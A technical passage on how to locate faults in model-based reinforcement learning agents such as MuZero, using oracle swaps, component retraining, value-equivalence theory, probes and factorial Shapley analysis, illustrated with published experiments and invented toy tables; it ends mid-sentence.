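An agent with exact dynamics and optimal values doesn't need to search more than one step ahead if it can compare all its actions. The planner can still limit performance when there are too many actions to compare or when the values belong to a weaker policy. The nearly identical kitchen candidates illustrate the first problem. The held-out oracle used real outcomes, but it could not choose a movement the model never proposed.

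A planner can also search in the wrong order. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a game with exact dynamics and no learned value function. At each of 20 steps, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. An agent that never stops receives 1. Each step towards the best outcome therefore appears to lower the reward, until the last one.

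AlphaZero's search, with equal prior probabilities for both actions, keeps returning to the early exits. Orseau and Munos state that it needs at least 10²⁰⁰ simulations to find the best path. Their formula gives about 10⁷⁷ for the same settings, which is also infeasible. Breadth-first search would need about a million steps. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, MuZero's performance collapsed with breadth-first search, probably because it exposed errors in the value function. In Orseau and Munos's example there are no such errors, and breadth-first search is a much better planner than AlphaZero's search.

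Similar failures occur in chess, where Leela Chess Zero searches using the exact rules. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a position with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after searching 60 million positions. It spent 92.5 percent of them on a different first move, because its policy prior gave that move twice the probability of the winning one. The winning line also includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search finds the checkmate. In a position from *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela's value network gave the correct move a 90 percent chance of winning, but its policy prior favoured a losing move. A different policy prior might help there, but a better value function hardly would.

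With few simulations, AlphaZero's search may not improve on its policy prior. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, that samples a set of first moves and repeatedly drops the weaker ones, which guarantees an improvement in theory. But *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this guarantee requires accurate values for the first moves. Replacing only the planner may therefore bring no gain until the value function is accurate too.

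## Retraining one component on shifted data

Oracle substitution needs a source of correct answers, which a robot on an unfamiliar floor does not have. Researchers can instead record what happens on that floor, retrain one learned part of the agent on the recordings while freezing the others, and measure how much of the lost return the agent recovers. They repeat this for each of the other parts, starting from the original agent each time, and finally retrain all the parts at once.

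Suppose an agent scores 80 points in ordinary mazes but only 50 when the floor turns to ice. The scores in this invented example are all for icy mazes:

| Retrained part | After training on icy mazes | After equal training on ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | 70 | 55 |
| Reward predictor | 51 | 50 |
| Value function | 62 | 58 |
| All parts | 66 | 57 |

Retraining the transition model recovers 20 of the 30 lost points, more than retraining any other part.

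### Controls

The last column controls for the effect of extra training. The value function gains 12 points when retrained on icy data, but it would have gained 8 from more training on ordinary mazes, so only 4 points are due to the icy data. Gains without a shift in the data also occur in practice. *AdaJEPA* (2026), a method that updates a learned model while the agent acts, consistently improved performance even in situations like those in the original training data.

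Every run should also use the same data and the same number of updates. If each agent collects its own data, an agent that improves early will reach more useful states and learn more from them. Even with equal data and updates, the comparison may favour small components, because a large component can overfit a small dataset. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025), agents that retrained every component overfitted sooner than agents that kept the encoder and decoder frozen.

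Retraining a full model can recover less performance than training a small added network. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot planner that succeeded in about 86 percent of attempts at a task with a box. Success fell to zero when the researchers shifted the box's centre of mass, and to 3.3 percent when they changed the friction. Retraining the full model recovered only some of this loss, while a small added network, trained separately for each change, raised success to 90 and 100 percent. Both figures are above the original 86 percent, so part of the gain may come from extra training on the task. A run on the unchanged box would test this.

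### Why recovery does not identify the fault

A retrained component can compensate for an error in another component. Suppose the icy mazes contain pits, and a player who stands next to a pit often slides in. Retraining the value function on icy games lowers its estimates for the cells around pits. The agent then avoids those cells and scores higher, although its transition model still predicts that the player won't slide.

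How far a retrained component can compensate for errors in the frozen ones depends on its training loss. MuZero trains its transition model partly on value errors. If the frozen value function overrates a position, the retrained transition model can learn to predict a different internal state that the value function rates correctly. The score then recovers even if the old transitions were correct. A model trained only to match encoded observations can compensate less, because its targets do not depend on rewards or values.

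Retraining one part can also make another part less accurate. *AdaWM* (2025), a study of autonomous driving, reports that retraining only the policy increased the mismatch between the learned dynamics and the real environment. A likely reason is that the new policy reached states that the model predicted less accurately. If the return stays low after such a run, the old policy may still have caused the low return before retraining.

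A failed recovery can also mean that the data lacked the necessary information. If the recorded games include no falls into a pit, the reward predictor can't learn the penalty for falling by retraining on them. Recovery also depends on which weights are retrained. When a maze's layout changed, *AdaJEPA* recovered less by updating only the transition model than by updating other sets of weights, but updating just that model's first layer was particularly effective. An experimenter who updated the whole transition model and tried nothing else could have underestimated how much retraining that model can help.

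### Simulation Distillation: from simulator to robot

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a physics simulator and then adapted them to real robots by retraining only the transition model. A robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole and screw a leg into a table. A four-legged robot had to cross two overlapping pads of memory foam, and a Teflon-covered slope with its feet wrapped in plastic.

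In simulation, the agents learned an encoder, a transition model, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy that suggests actions to the planner. The training data consisted of 100,000 simulated attempts for each arm task and about 100 million time steps for the four-legged robot, including deliberate mistakes and recoveries. On the real robot, the researchers froze everything except the transition model, which they trained to predict the internal state that the frozen encoder produces from each later observation. This training requires no real-world rewards.

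The four-legged robot made five attempts at each speed before and after this retraining, which used about 36 minutes of real data for the slope and 32 for the foam:

| Surface and speed | Average distance | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (1.82 m), 0.1 m/s | 0.70 → 1.78 m | 0 → 4 |
| Slope, 0.3 m/s | 0.43 → 1.82 m | 0 → 5 |
| Slope, 0.5 m/s | 0.90 → 1.82 m | 0 → 5 |
| Foam (3.00 m), 0.2 m/s | 2.98 → 3.00 m | 3 → 5 |
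| Foam, 0.7 m/s | 2.39 → 3.00 m | 2 → 5 |
| Foam, 1.2 m/s | 1.70 → 3.00 m | 0 → 5 |

After retraining, the transition model's prediction loss on a slope attempt held out of training fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The old model predicted that the robot's front foot would hold, while the retrained one correctly predicted that it would slip. On the arm tasks, successes per minute rose to about 1.5 to 2 times their initial level.

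The slope is a good check on the method because the researchers made the surface slippery themselves, so they knew the dynamics had changed. The paper has no control run with extra simulated data, but more of the same training is unlikely to explain a rise from 0 to 14 successes in 15 attempts. The arm tasks are harder to interpret because real camera images also differ from simulated ones.

Levy and colleagues then tried unfreezing other parts during adaptation. When they unfroze the encoder, the agent lost all its performance. The reward predictor and value function had been trained on the old encoder's internal states. If a retrained encoder represents a peg above the hole differently, the frozen value function may give that position the value of a dropped peg. The real-world loss includes no reward or value errors, so it doesn't keep the internal states compatible with those two parts.

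With the value function unfrozen, the agent forgot much of what it had learned in simulation. The value function had to learn from a few real attempts which early actions led to success much later. The researchers did not try unfreezing the reward predictor, because accurate step-by-step reward labels are rarely available outside a simulator.

These failures show that this kind of retraining damaged the encoder and value function, but not that the original versions were accurate on the real robots. The ablation seems to have unfrozen each part alongside the transition model, so it did not test how much the value function could recover alone. Levy and colleagues have some separate evidence that the value function still worked. Its estimates rose steadily during a successful peg insertion and dropped sharply in another attempt when the robot let go of the peg. But they warn that a frozen value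 function can limit performance once it no longer distinguishes good attempts from better ones.

One argument is that the reward predictor and value function only need to rank real situations correctly, so retraining the transition model can succeed even if both have sizeable errors.

Two methods that retrained the policy directly did much worse. Their initial policy completed 3 of 15 slope attempts, but neither method completed any after training on the same amount of real data. These methods use different algorithms and have no planner, so the comparison does not isolate the policy as a component.

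### Rollback: freezing the world model while the policy learns

Researchers can also reverse the comparison by updating everything and then freezing one part. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rollback* with a video world model in which a robot policy practises three tasks: pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, throwing a ball into a bucket, and playing tabletop curling against a person.

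Training starts from situations the real robot has recorded. A tree search tries alternative actions inside the video model, and a separate reward model classifies each imagined attempt as a success or failure. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the actions that led to more successes. Meanwhile, the robot keeps acting with the latest policy, and the researchers use its recordings to update the video model. The frozen version omits these updates.

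| Measure | Frozen world model | Updated world model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks: extractions in a row | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Blocks: success rate | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Blocks: pushes that hit the target block | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Ball tossing: success rate | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Curling: success rate | 52.6% | 64.4% |

The difference in block success is 104 versus 97 successes in 150 attempts, which could easily be chance. The other two tasks give stronger evidence. With a frozen model, the policy barely improved on its initial 25.6 percent in ball tossing and gained little on its initial 51.1 percent in curling.

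*Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) also reports that the policy learns better when the world model keeps training, and attributes this to the policy reaching unfamiliar states as it changes.

The frozen version of *Rollback* nevertheless differs in more than the world model:

- The search runs inside the world model, so updating the model changes the labels from which the policy learns.
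- A different policy makes different real attempts. These go into the policy's own training data, the next update of the world model, and the starting points for later searches.
- The reward model keeps its weights but has to judge different videos, which can affect its accuracy.

The comparison is therefore a training-time swap. The finished robot acts without the world model, so the whole difference in success comes from the policy.

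In another test, Luo and colleagues changed only the world model. They replayed the recorded actions of 64 real curling attempts in both the frozen and the updated model, three times each. The average pixel error was 19.5 in the frozen model and 13.0 in the updated one. In one replay, the frozen model moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, which would change the score and thus the label. However, the updated model had been trained on these 64 attempts, so the test does not show how well it predicts new ones.

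To isolate the effect on the policy, the researchers could fix one policy and one set of real attempts and run the search once in each world model. They could then train two copies of the policy, one on each resulting set of labels, without collecting more data in between.

### Changing only the reward

An experimenter can also change one known property of the environment and see whether the agent's behaviour adapts everywhere. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), based on experiments with people and rodents. LoCA changes the reward in only one place, whereas the Meta-World tests gave the agent a whole new task.

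The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, initially worth 4 and 2 points. The agent trains throughout the environment until it has learned to head for T1 from most places. Then T1's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it can observe the new reward but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. The experimenter then tests the agent from starting points outside the zone, where it should now head for T2.

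Only one reward prediction has to change, but the values of almost all states depend on it. An agent with a good model can work out the new values without revisiting those states, whereas a model-free agent has to learn them again from experience.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured slow adaptation in training steps, so a score of 1,000 is equivalent to failing every test for 1,000 steps. In a small gridworld, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards and recomputed all its values scored zero, while Sarsa(λ), a method without a model, scored about 14,900. On a car-driving task, MuZero's best score was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), but MuZero still needed new experience outside the zone.

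Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test. One of their gridworld comparisons shows how the planner can keep an agent from recovering even after a faulty component has been repaired. Two agents learned the same kind of one-step model. After every step, the first recomputed the value of a randomly chosen state, and the second recomputed the value of its current state. Only the first adapted, because the second never updated values outside the zone. An experimenter who retrained the second agent's reward predictor and saw no recovery might wrongly conclude that the old reward prediction had been fine.

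Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet, which plans with a learned model, and DreamerV2, which trains its policy inside one. Both failed when a simulated two-jointed arm had to switch targets. When DreamerV2 kept all its old data, it continued to overestimate the reward at T1 because the data contained many examples worth 4 points. When the researchers cleared the old data at the change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

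*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) made both agents pass the test by changing which data they kept. When a new observation arrives and the agent already has enough data from nearby states, the method deletes the oldest of those nearby observations. This removes outdated rewards around T1 and preserves the data from everywhere else. DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 points for T1 with a large ordinary buffer and about 1, the correct value, with the new buffer. The earlier failures were therefore largely due to the data, since the networks could learn the new reward once the data were right.

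*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) came closer to retraining a single component. Its model has separate reward outputs for T1, T2 and the remaining states. When the agent detects an unexpected reward, it freezes the rest of the model and retrains only the affected output. The value function continues to learn from the model's predictions for all regions. In versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer, these agents adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer.

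### Changing only the transitions

Alver and colleagues also tested a version of LoCA in which the zone around T1 becomes slippery when the reward changes, so that the agent slips with probability 0.2. They report a similar pattern of results, even for agents that freeze the transition model and so cannot learn about slipping. This is probably because the agent cannot leave the zone, and from outside it, T2 is the best choice whether or not the zone is slippery. An agent can therefore recover its return with a transition model that is still wrong.

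Newer tests change only the transitions. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) keeps the observations, scoring and starting positions the same, and hides the score from the agent while it adapts. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) lowers the mass or raises the damping in a maze task, and tests new layouts and object shapes separately. This design keeps the environment's rewards fixed, although the value function may still need updating.

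Unlike LoCA, neither test confines the agent's new experience to one area. A closer equivalent would block a corridor and let the agent encounter the obstacle only from nearby cells. The experimenter would then start the agent far away and see whether it takes the longer route. The local-forgetting buffer might need changes for this test, because it learns early in training which states are close together and then keeps those distances fixed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that a change in the transitions can alter these distances.

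## Latent models with no ground-truth counterpart

When a transition model predicts positions or images, researchers can check its output against the simulator. MuZero's transition model instead outputs a latent state, a list of numbers that only the agent's own networks use and that has no counterpart in the game. Researchers therefore have to define the correct latent state before they can judge whether a prediction is wrong or replace it with the correct one.

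### Models that agree on every value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judge a model by the planning results it gives, whatever its states look like. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. One step of planning under a policy π turns v into

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

where π chooses the action a. Let T̃_π be the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions F, if

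T̃_π v = T_π v  for every π in Π and every v in F

Fewer models qualify as the set of policies and the set of functions grow. For example, an environment might have 100 states, 5 actions and known rewards, with a set of policies that covers every action. Each new function that is not a weighted sum of earlier ones then lowers the maximum number of degrees of freedom left in the model by 500. After 100 such functions, only the true model qualifies.

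Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, proposed a looser condition that ignores functions no policy could have as its value. A model is proper value equivalent for Π if

Ṽ_π(s) = V_π(s)  for every state s and every π in Π

where Ṽ_π is the value that π would have if the model were the real environment.

Suppose a tunnel leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. In either room, every action earns 10 points and ends the game. One model has the correct probabilities, and the other always predicts the red room. With a discount of 0.9, they compare as follows:

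| Quantity | Correct model | Always red |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the red room | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the blue room | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the tunnel | 9 | 9 |
| One planning step from the tunnel, with v(red) = 0 and v(blue) = 10 | 4.5 | 0 |

The always-red model mispredicts half of all transitions but gives every policy the correct value in every state. It is therefore proper value equivalent for all policies, and replacing it with the true model would gain nothing. It fails only for the function in the last row, which is not the value function of any policy.

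In a gridworld with four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a proper value-equivalent model that moved the agent diagonally, which the real environment does not allow. They proved that planning perfectly in such a model gives an optimal policy for the real environment if the model gives the correct values for all deterministic policies. The guarantee is lost if the model is wrong about even one of them, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

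MuZero's training falls far short of this condition. Under some simplifying assumptions, its loss limits the model's value error only for the policy that collects the data. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored past policies with their value functions and trained the model on those as well, which raised MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games.

### Choosing a reference

No single next internal state is the correct one. If we reorder the numbers in every internal state in the same way and adjust the networks to match, the agent plays exactly as before. Even with the networks fixed, many internal states can lead to the same rewards, values and action probabilities. "Dynamics error" in an internal state therefore has no meaning until the experimenter chooses a reference. There are four common substitutes for a true next state:

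| Substitute | What it tests or replaces | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the true next observation after every imagined step | Transition model | Keeps the encoder's errors |
| Use the simulator in place of the encoder and transition model | Both together, and usually the reward predictor | The value function and policy prior cannot read simulator states |
| Compare predicted sums of rewards with real ones | Encoder, transition model and reward predictor together | Misses wrong states that have the right rewards |
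| Train a decoder or probe on the internal states | The information they contain | Does not show whether the planner uses it |

Re-encoding is a partial oracle because the simulator supplies the true next observation, but the learned encoder still turns it into an internal state. If the encoder leaves out the speed of a ball, the re-encoded state leaves it out too. Hamrick and colleagues probably used re-encoding to connect the simulator to MuZero's value function and policy prior.

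Researchers can also measure how far the predicted state is from the re-encoded state. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with internal states of only four or eight numbers. They followed successful drives both by encoding each real state and by encoding only the first and applying the transition model from there. The two paths ended up in different regions of the internal space, because MuZero's loss does not require them to match.

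By this measure the model was badly wrong, but it could still guide the car. In a "blindfold" test, the agents saw the real state only once every few steps and otherwise relied on their predictions. All the agents still solved the task when they saw only every tenth state, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps. One agent, trained with an extra loss that pulled predicted states towards encoded ones, managed 200 steps without a new observation. The blindfold results come from a single run per agent.

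A small distance can also be misleading, because an encoder that turns every observation into the same internal state makes the next state trivial to predict. Jiang (2024) explains in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that training can move the encoder in this direction because the encoder determines both the model's input and its target, so making the target easier to predict can reduce the loss.

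Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned this comparison into a score called latent rollout consistency. It measures how much of the variation in the re-encoded states the model predicts after H steps, with 100 percent for a perfect match. To test what affects the score, they planned with the true simulator on a cart-pole swing-up task and deliberately added errors. When they added noise to the transitions, the score and the return fell together. When the transitions were exact but the encoder was noisy, the score collapsed while the return could stay high. A low score can therefore come from the encoder and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent performs badly.

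The researchers then tested trained agents on three simple control tasks. Agents trained for a task often earned high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. However, the researchers scored these predictions on episodes with random actions and measured reward from the agents' own behaviour, so the models may have been more accurate on the states the agents visited. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the prediction score after 30 steps was unrelated to reward (rank correlation −0.11).

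In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward predictor, value function and policy, and planned with its frozen transition model alone. Agents with high consistency scores did as well as before. On two tasks, agents that learned from images had consistency scores near zero, and their rewards dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that the removed parts had been compensating for a poor transition model. But without a value function, the planner has to look much further ahead to swing up a pole, so the test also requires a better transition model than the complete agent needs.

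### Decoders and probes

A decoder turns an internal state back into an image, and a probe is a small network that predicts one property, such as a position, from that state. Researchers can compare the output of either with the real game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents with a decoder on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

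In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed clear for several imagined moves, but were blurry after twenty. Positions from the start of training, which the finished agent no longer reached, were decoded less well. The Atari images were poorer throughout. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball was missing even when the decoder received the encoding of the current screen.

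Yet the Breakout agent scored 359 points, which is hardly possible without information about the ball. The internal state probably contained this information, but the decoder failed to show it. The ball covers only a few pixels of a 96×96 image, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss.

Guei and colleagues also varied the weights of the decoder loss and of a second loss that aligned predicted states with encoded ones. With the second loss on, the Breakout agent with the lowest decoder weight produced mostly incorrect images and scored 384. An agent with 25 times that weight produced much clearer images and scored 359. The difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that clearer images mean better play. Similarly, Anand and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss improved the decoded predictions on Chaser without raising the score.

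Some states in a search have no real counterpart. MuZero's search does not check whether a game has ended, so it continues simulating moves after a win. In Gomoku, the decoder produced blurry boards for these states and for moves onto occupied points. No correct board exists for comparison, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of the game, so the search still favoured the winning line.

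Search can also average out errors. Guei and colleagues compared the value of each predicted state with the value that the same network gave to the encoded real state. This measures only the error that prediction adds, because any mistake the value function makes about both states cancels out. Averaging 15 or 30 values along an imagined path made the error much smaller in Go, where overestimates and underestimates offset each other, but made no difference in Pong. Larger searches improved play in the two board games, but with thousands of simulations the agents got worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

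Good probe results do not guarantee good planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four models on Push-T. Linear probes recovered the state about equally well from all four, explaining 89 or 90 percent of its variation, but the models' success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. These probes read encoded observations, so they test the encoder and provide little evidence about the transition model.

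Probes can still help rule out an explanation. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), one model matched or beat a rival on every probe in a two-room navigation task but planned worse. The paper concludes that the cause is probably the transition model or the planner. A component swap could then show which one is responsible.

### How well MuZero predicts returns

He and colleagues avoided internal states altogether by comparing rewards. For a sequence of h actions from a real state, they defined the value prediction error as

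| Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ r̂ₖ |

where k runs from 0 to h − 1, rₖ is the real reward and r̂ₖ is the reward that MuZero predicts. For a policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences it might choose before taking the absolute value. Talvitie's hallucinated reward error instead adds up the absolute differences at each step, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel there as they can here.

The team trained 30 agents with different random seeds on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout (though the appendix lists only ten seeds for Breakout). They started every test from states the agent itself visited.

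The first test measured how accurately each model evaluated the agent's own policy, including its search. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest. The longest horizon was the number of steps the models were unrolled for in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

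For the second test, the researchers listed every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, so this gave 256 sequences per state. They then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent's choices became less varied.

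Many of these are sequences no sensible agent would follow, so in the third test the researchers used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. If a model undervalues the better policy the agent will eventually learn, more search in that model will not find it.

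The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because policies differ little in reward over five steps. With the horizon extended to 50 steps in all three environments, errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

These errors arose in familiar starting states, with only the behaviour changed. In a new maze, the starting states would be unfamiliar as well. The measure also assigns zero error to any sequence that earns no reward in either the game or the model, even if the two end in completely different places.

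### The policy prior as protection

These errors help explain the results of He and colleagues' planning test, which replaced the value function with random rollouts. The test covered all four combinations of model (learned or true) and prior (policy or uniform). Search helped much less with the learned model than with the true one, and with the uniform prior the learned model helped only in Cart Pole. In Breakout, search with the learned model never beat the policy prior alone, even when that prior guided the search.

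Replacing the policy prior with a uniform one hurt search more in the learned model than in the true one, except in Breakout. A poor prior mainly wastes simulations in the true model, so a larger search can make up for it, but extra simulations did not close the gap quickly in the learned model. A uniform prior leads the search into unlikely action sequences, where the learned model's predictions are worst, so extra simulations there only add bad predictions.

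The researchers checked this explanation in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps by measuring the value prediction error on the paths that the search followed. With the policy prior, the search visited actions in proportions closer to that prior, and the prediction errors were smaller. They conclude that the policy prior keeps MuZero's search in regions where the model is more accurate.

The random rollouts make this a harsh test. They ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, while training had unrolled the model for only ten, and the model predicts poorly for random actions. MuZero's normal search doesn't use random rollouts. The experiment shows that the model cannot support planning on its own, but it probably overstates how much model errors harm the complete agent.

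Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it better representations of values and policies, though they caution that their results may not carry over to agents trained with additional losses, such as reconstruction. Their suggestion fits Anand and colleagues' finding that learning a model helped even an agent that never searched.

### Two counterexamples to the MuZero loss

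More data would not necessarily fix such a model. Jiang constructed two small environments in which a loss like MuZero's fails to identify the true model. The loss compares real rewards with those the model predicts for the same recorded sequence of actions, and omits MuZero's value and policy targets.

In the first environment, the agent enters room A or room C with equal probability, whatever its first action. In A, going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing, and in C the rewards are reversed. A wrong model always predicts a third room, B, where either action earns half a point.

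Suppose the agent went left and received a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the room. The true model draws its own room at random, so its predicted reward differs from the recorded one half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its squared error is always 1/4. The wrong model therefore has the lower expected loss, even with unlimited data. An agent that looks at the room and picks the right direction always earns a reward of 1, but the wrong model predicts only 1/2 for it.

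The second environment is a deterministic corridor of H steps. At each step, the agent chooses left or right and moves forward either way. The reward depends only on the last choice, with 1 point for left and nothing for right. The wrong model keeps a record of all past choices and makes the same predictions as the true one, except that it predicts 100 points for choosing right every time.

Data from random choices cover every position and both actions there equally well. But with H = 30, only about one game in a billion consists entirely of right turns. A million recorded games would almost certainly contain none, so the two models would have the same loss. A planner that used the wrong model would turn right at every step and earn nothing. A loss that compared predicted positions with real ones would expose the wrong model after its first right turn.

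The first example proves that minimizing this loss in a stochastic environment can select a model that gives wrong value estimates for some policies, however much data there is. The second proves that even in a deterministic environment, good coverage of states and actions does not guarantee a good model from a realistic amount of data. The data may have to cover whole action sequences.

Neither example shows that such failures are common. Jiang points out that the loss may be justified in more structured problems, such as some forms of linear control. The corridor example also assumes a fixed dataset. A MuZero agent that was still learning would try the 100-point route, earn nothing and correct its model, but an agent that has finished training can't make this correction when it searches in a new maze.

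### Correcting the loss

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, analysed a family of losses that compare values predicted through the model with values from real data. MuZero's value loss belongs to it. For a model that draws its next state at random, the expected loss is, apart from noise in the data,

(error in the average predicted value)² + variance of the predicted values

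The second term penalizes a model for being random even when the environment is random too. The proposed correction is to draw at least two next states from the model, estimate the variance and subtract it. In Jiang's room example, the same correction would lower the true model's loss from 1/2 to 1/4, equal to the wrong model's loss. Both models predict the correct average reward for every fixed sequence of actions, so a loss based on averages cannot distinguish them.

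MuZero's loss can also teach the value function wrong values, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that this happens even if the true environment replaces the model. Suppose a door leads to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0, with equal probability. The recorded game entered one room, and the simulator independently enters one too. The loss then moves the value of the simulated room towards the return from the recorded one, so over many games both rooms end up with a value of 5. Giving MuZero a perfect but random simulator during training could therefore damage its value function. To avoid this, the researchers recommend training the value function separately, with a standard loss that compares each state's value with what followed that same state.

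Ordinary MuZero avoids both problems because its transition model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can correctly predict average values one step ahead in a random environment. In the door example, it would predict an internal state worth 5. The agent never enters a room worth 5, so comparing this prediction with a re-encoding of the real observation would make it look wrong every time.

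Adding a loss that pulls predictions towards encoded observations can create a conflict here. If the encodings of the two rooms are −1 and 1, that loss favours their average, 0. The value function might assign any number to 0, and is sure to assign 5 only if it is linear between the two encodings.

In small random environments with a fixed policy and true rewards, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were nearly deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also tested seven difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. For agents with stochastic transition models, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved returns on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models also outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. The researchers suggest that randomness in the predictions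 makes it harder for the critic to exploit the model's errors.

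## Interacting errors and shifts caused by the swap itself

Replacing one part with an oracle can lower an agent's return, as in the planning-score example and Talvitie's Shooter experiments. This may happen because errors in two parts had cancelled each other out, or because the swap gives the remaining parts inputs they have not learned to handle.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A leads to state x, which gives a reward of 1, and action B leads to state y, which gives a reward of 0. The learned transition model predicts that A leads to y and B leads to x, and the reward predictor assigns 0 to x and 1 to y.

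| Transitions | Rewards | Predicted reward of A | Predicted reward of B | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| True | Learned | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| Learned | True | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| True | True | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |

Both learned parts are wrong about everything, yet the agent acts perfectly. Replacing either part alone with its oracle lowers the return from 1 to 0, so each part has a headroom of −1. An experimenter who tried only single swaps might think that both learned parts were better than the truth, while one who tried only the joint swap would see no change and might think that both were already correct.

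Training won't remove this pair of errors if the loss depends only on the final prediction. After action A, the agent predicts a reward of 1 and receives 1, so the loss is zero. But if a new level has a third action, C, that also leads to x, and the transition model happens to predict this correctly, the reward predictor will still assign 0 to x and the agent will undervalue C.

### Measuring the interaction

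In a second invented example, both oracles help, but they help far more together:

| | Learned rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned transitions | 20 | 30 |
| True transitions | 35 | 80 |

The dynamics oracle adds 15 points and the reward oracle adds 10, but the two together add 60. This could happen if the transition model wrongly predicts that a door stays shut and the reward predictor gives no value to the treasure behind it. The interaction is

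J(both) − J(dynamics only) − J(reward only) + J(neither) = 80 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 35

More than half of the joint gain therefore depends on having both oracles. In the example with cancelling errors, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. It can also be negative, as in the earlier planning-score example, where either oracle removed the same 3.6 points of error.

A factorial design tests every combination of learned and true parts. With k parts there are 2ᵏ combinations, which makes 8 for three parts and 32 for five. Test-time swaps only require more episodes for each combination, but training-time swaps require a newly trained agent for each, so five parts and ten random seeds would take 320 training runs.

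An interaction is also harder to measure than a single headroom figure because it combines the noise of four averages instead of two. If the averages are independent and equally noisy, the experimenter needs twice as many episodes per combination for the same precision. Using the same levels and random seeds for every combination usually reduces the noise.

Researchers often summarize a factorial experiment with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who contributed to it. They add the oracles one at a time, record how much the return rises at each step, and average over all possible orders. The second example has only two orders:

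| Order | Gain from true transitions | Gain from true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions first | 35 − 20 = 15 | 80 − 35 = 45 |
| Rewards first | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 32.5 | 27.5 |

With two parts, each part's share is its own headroom plus half the interaction. The transition model's share is 15 + 17.5 = 32.5 and the reward predictor's is 10 + 17.5 = 27.5, which add up to the joint gain of 60.

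With n parts there are n! orders, but the gain from an oracle depends only on which others are already in place. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies Shapley values to teams of language models, therefore groups the orders by the set S that comes first and gives each set the weight

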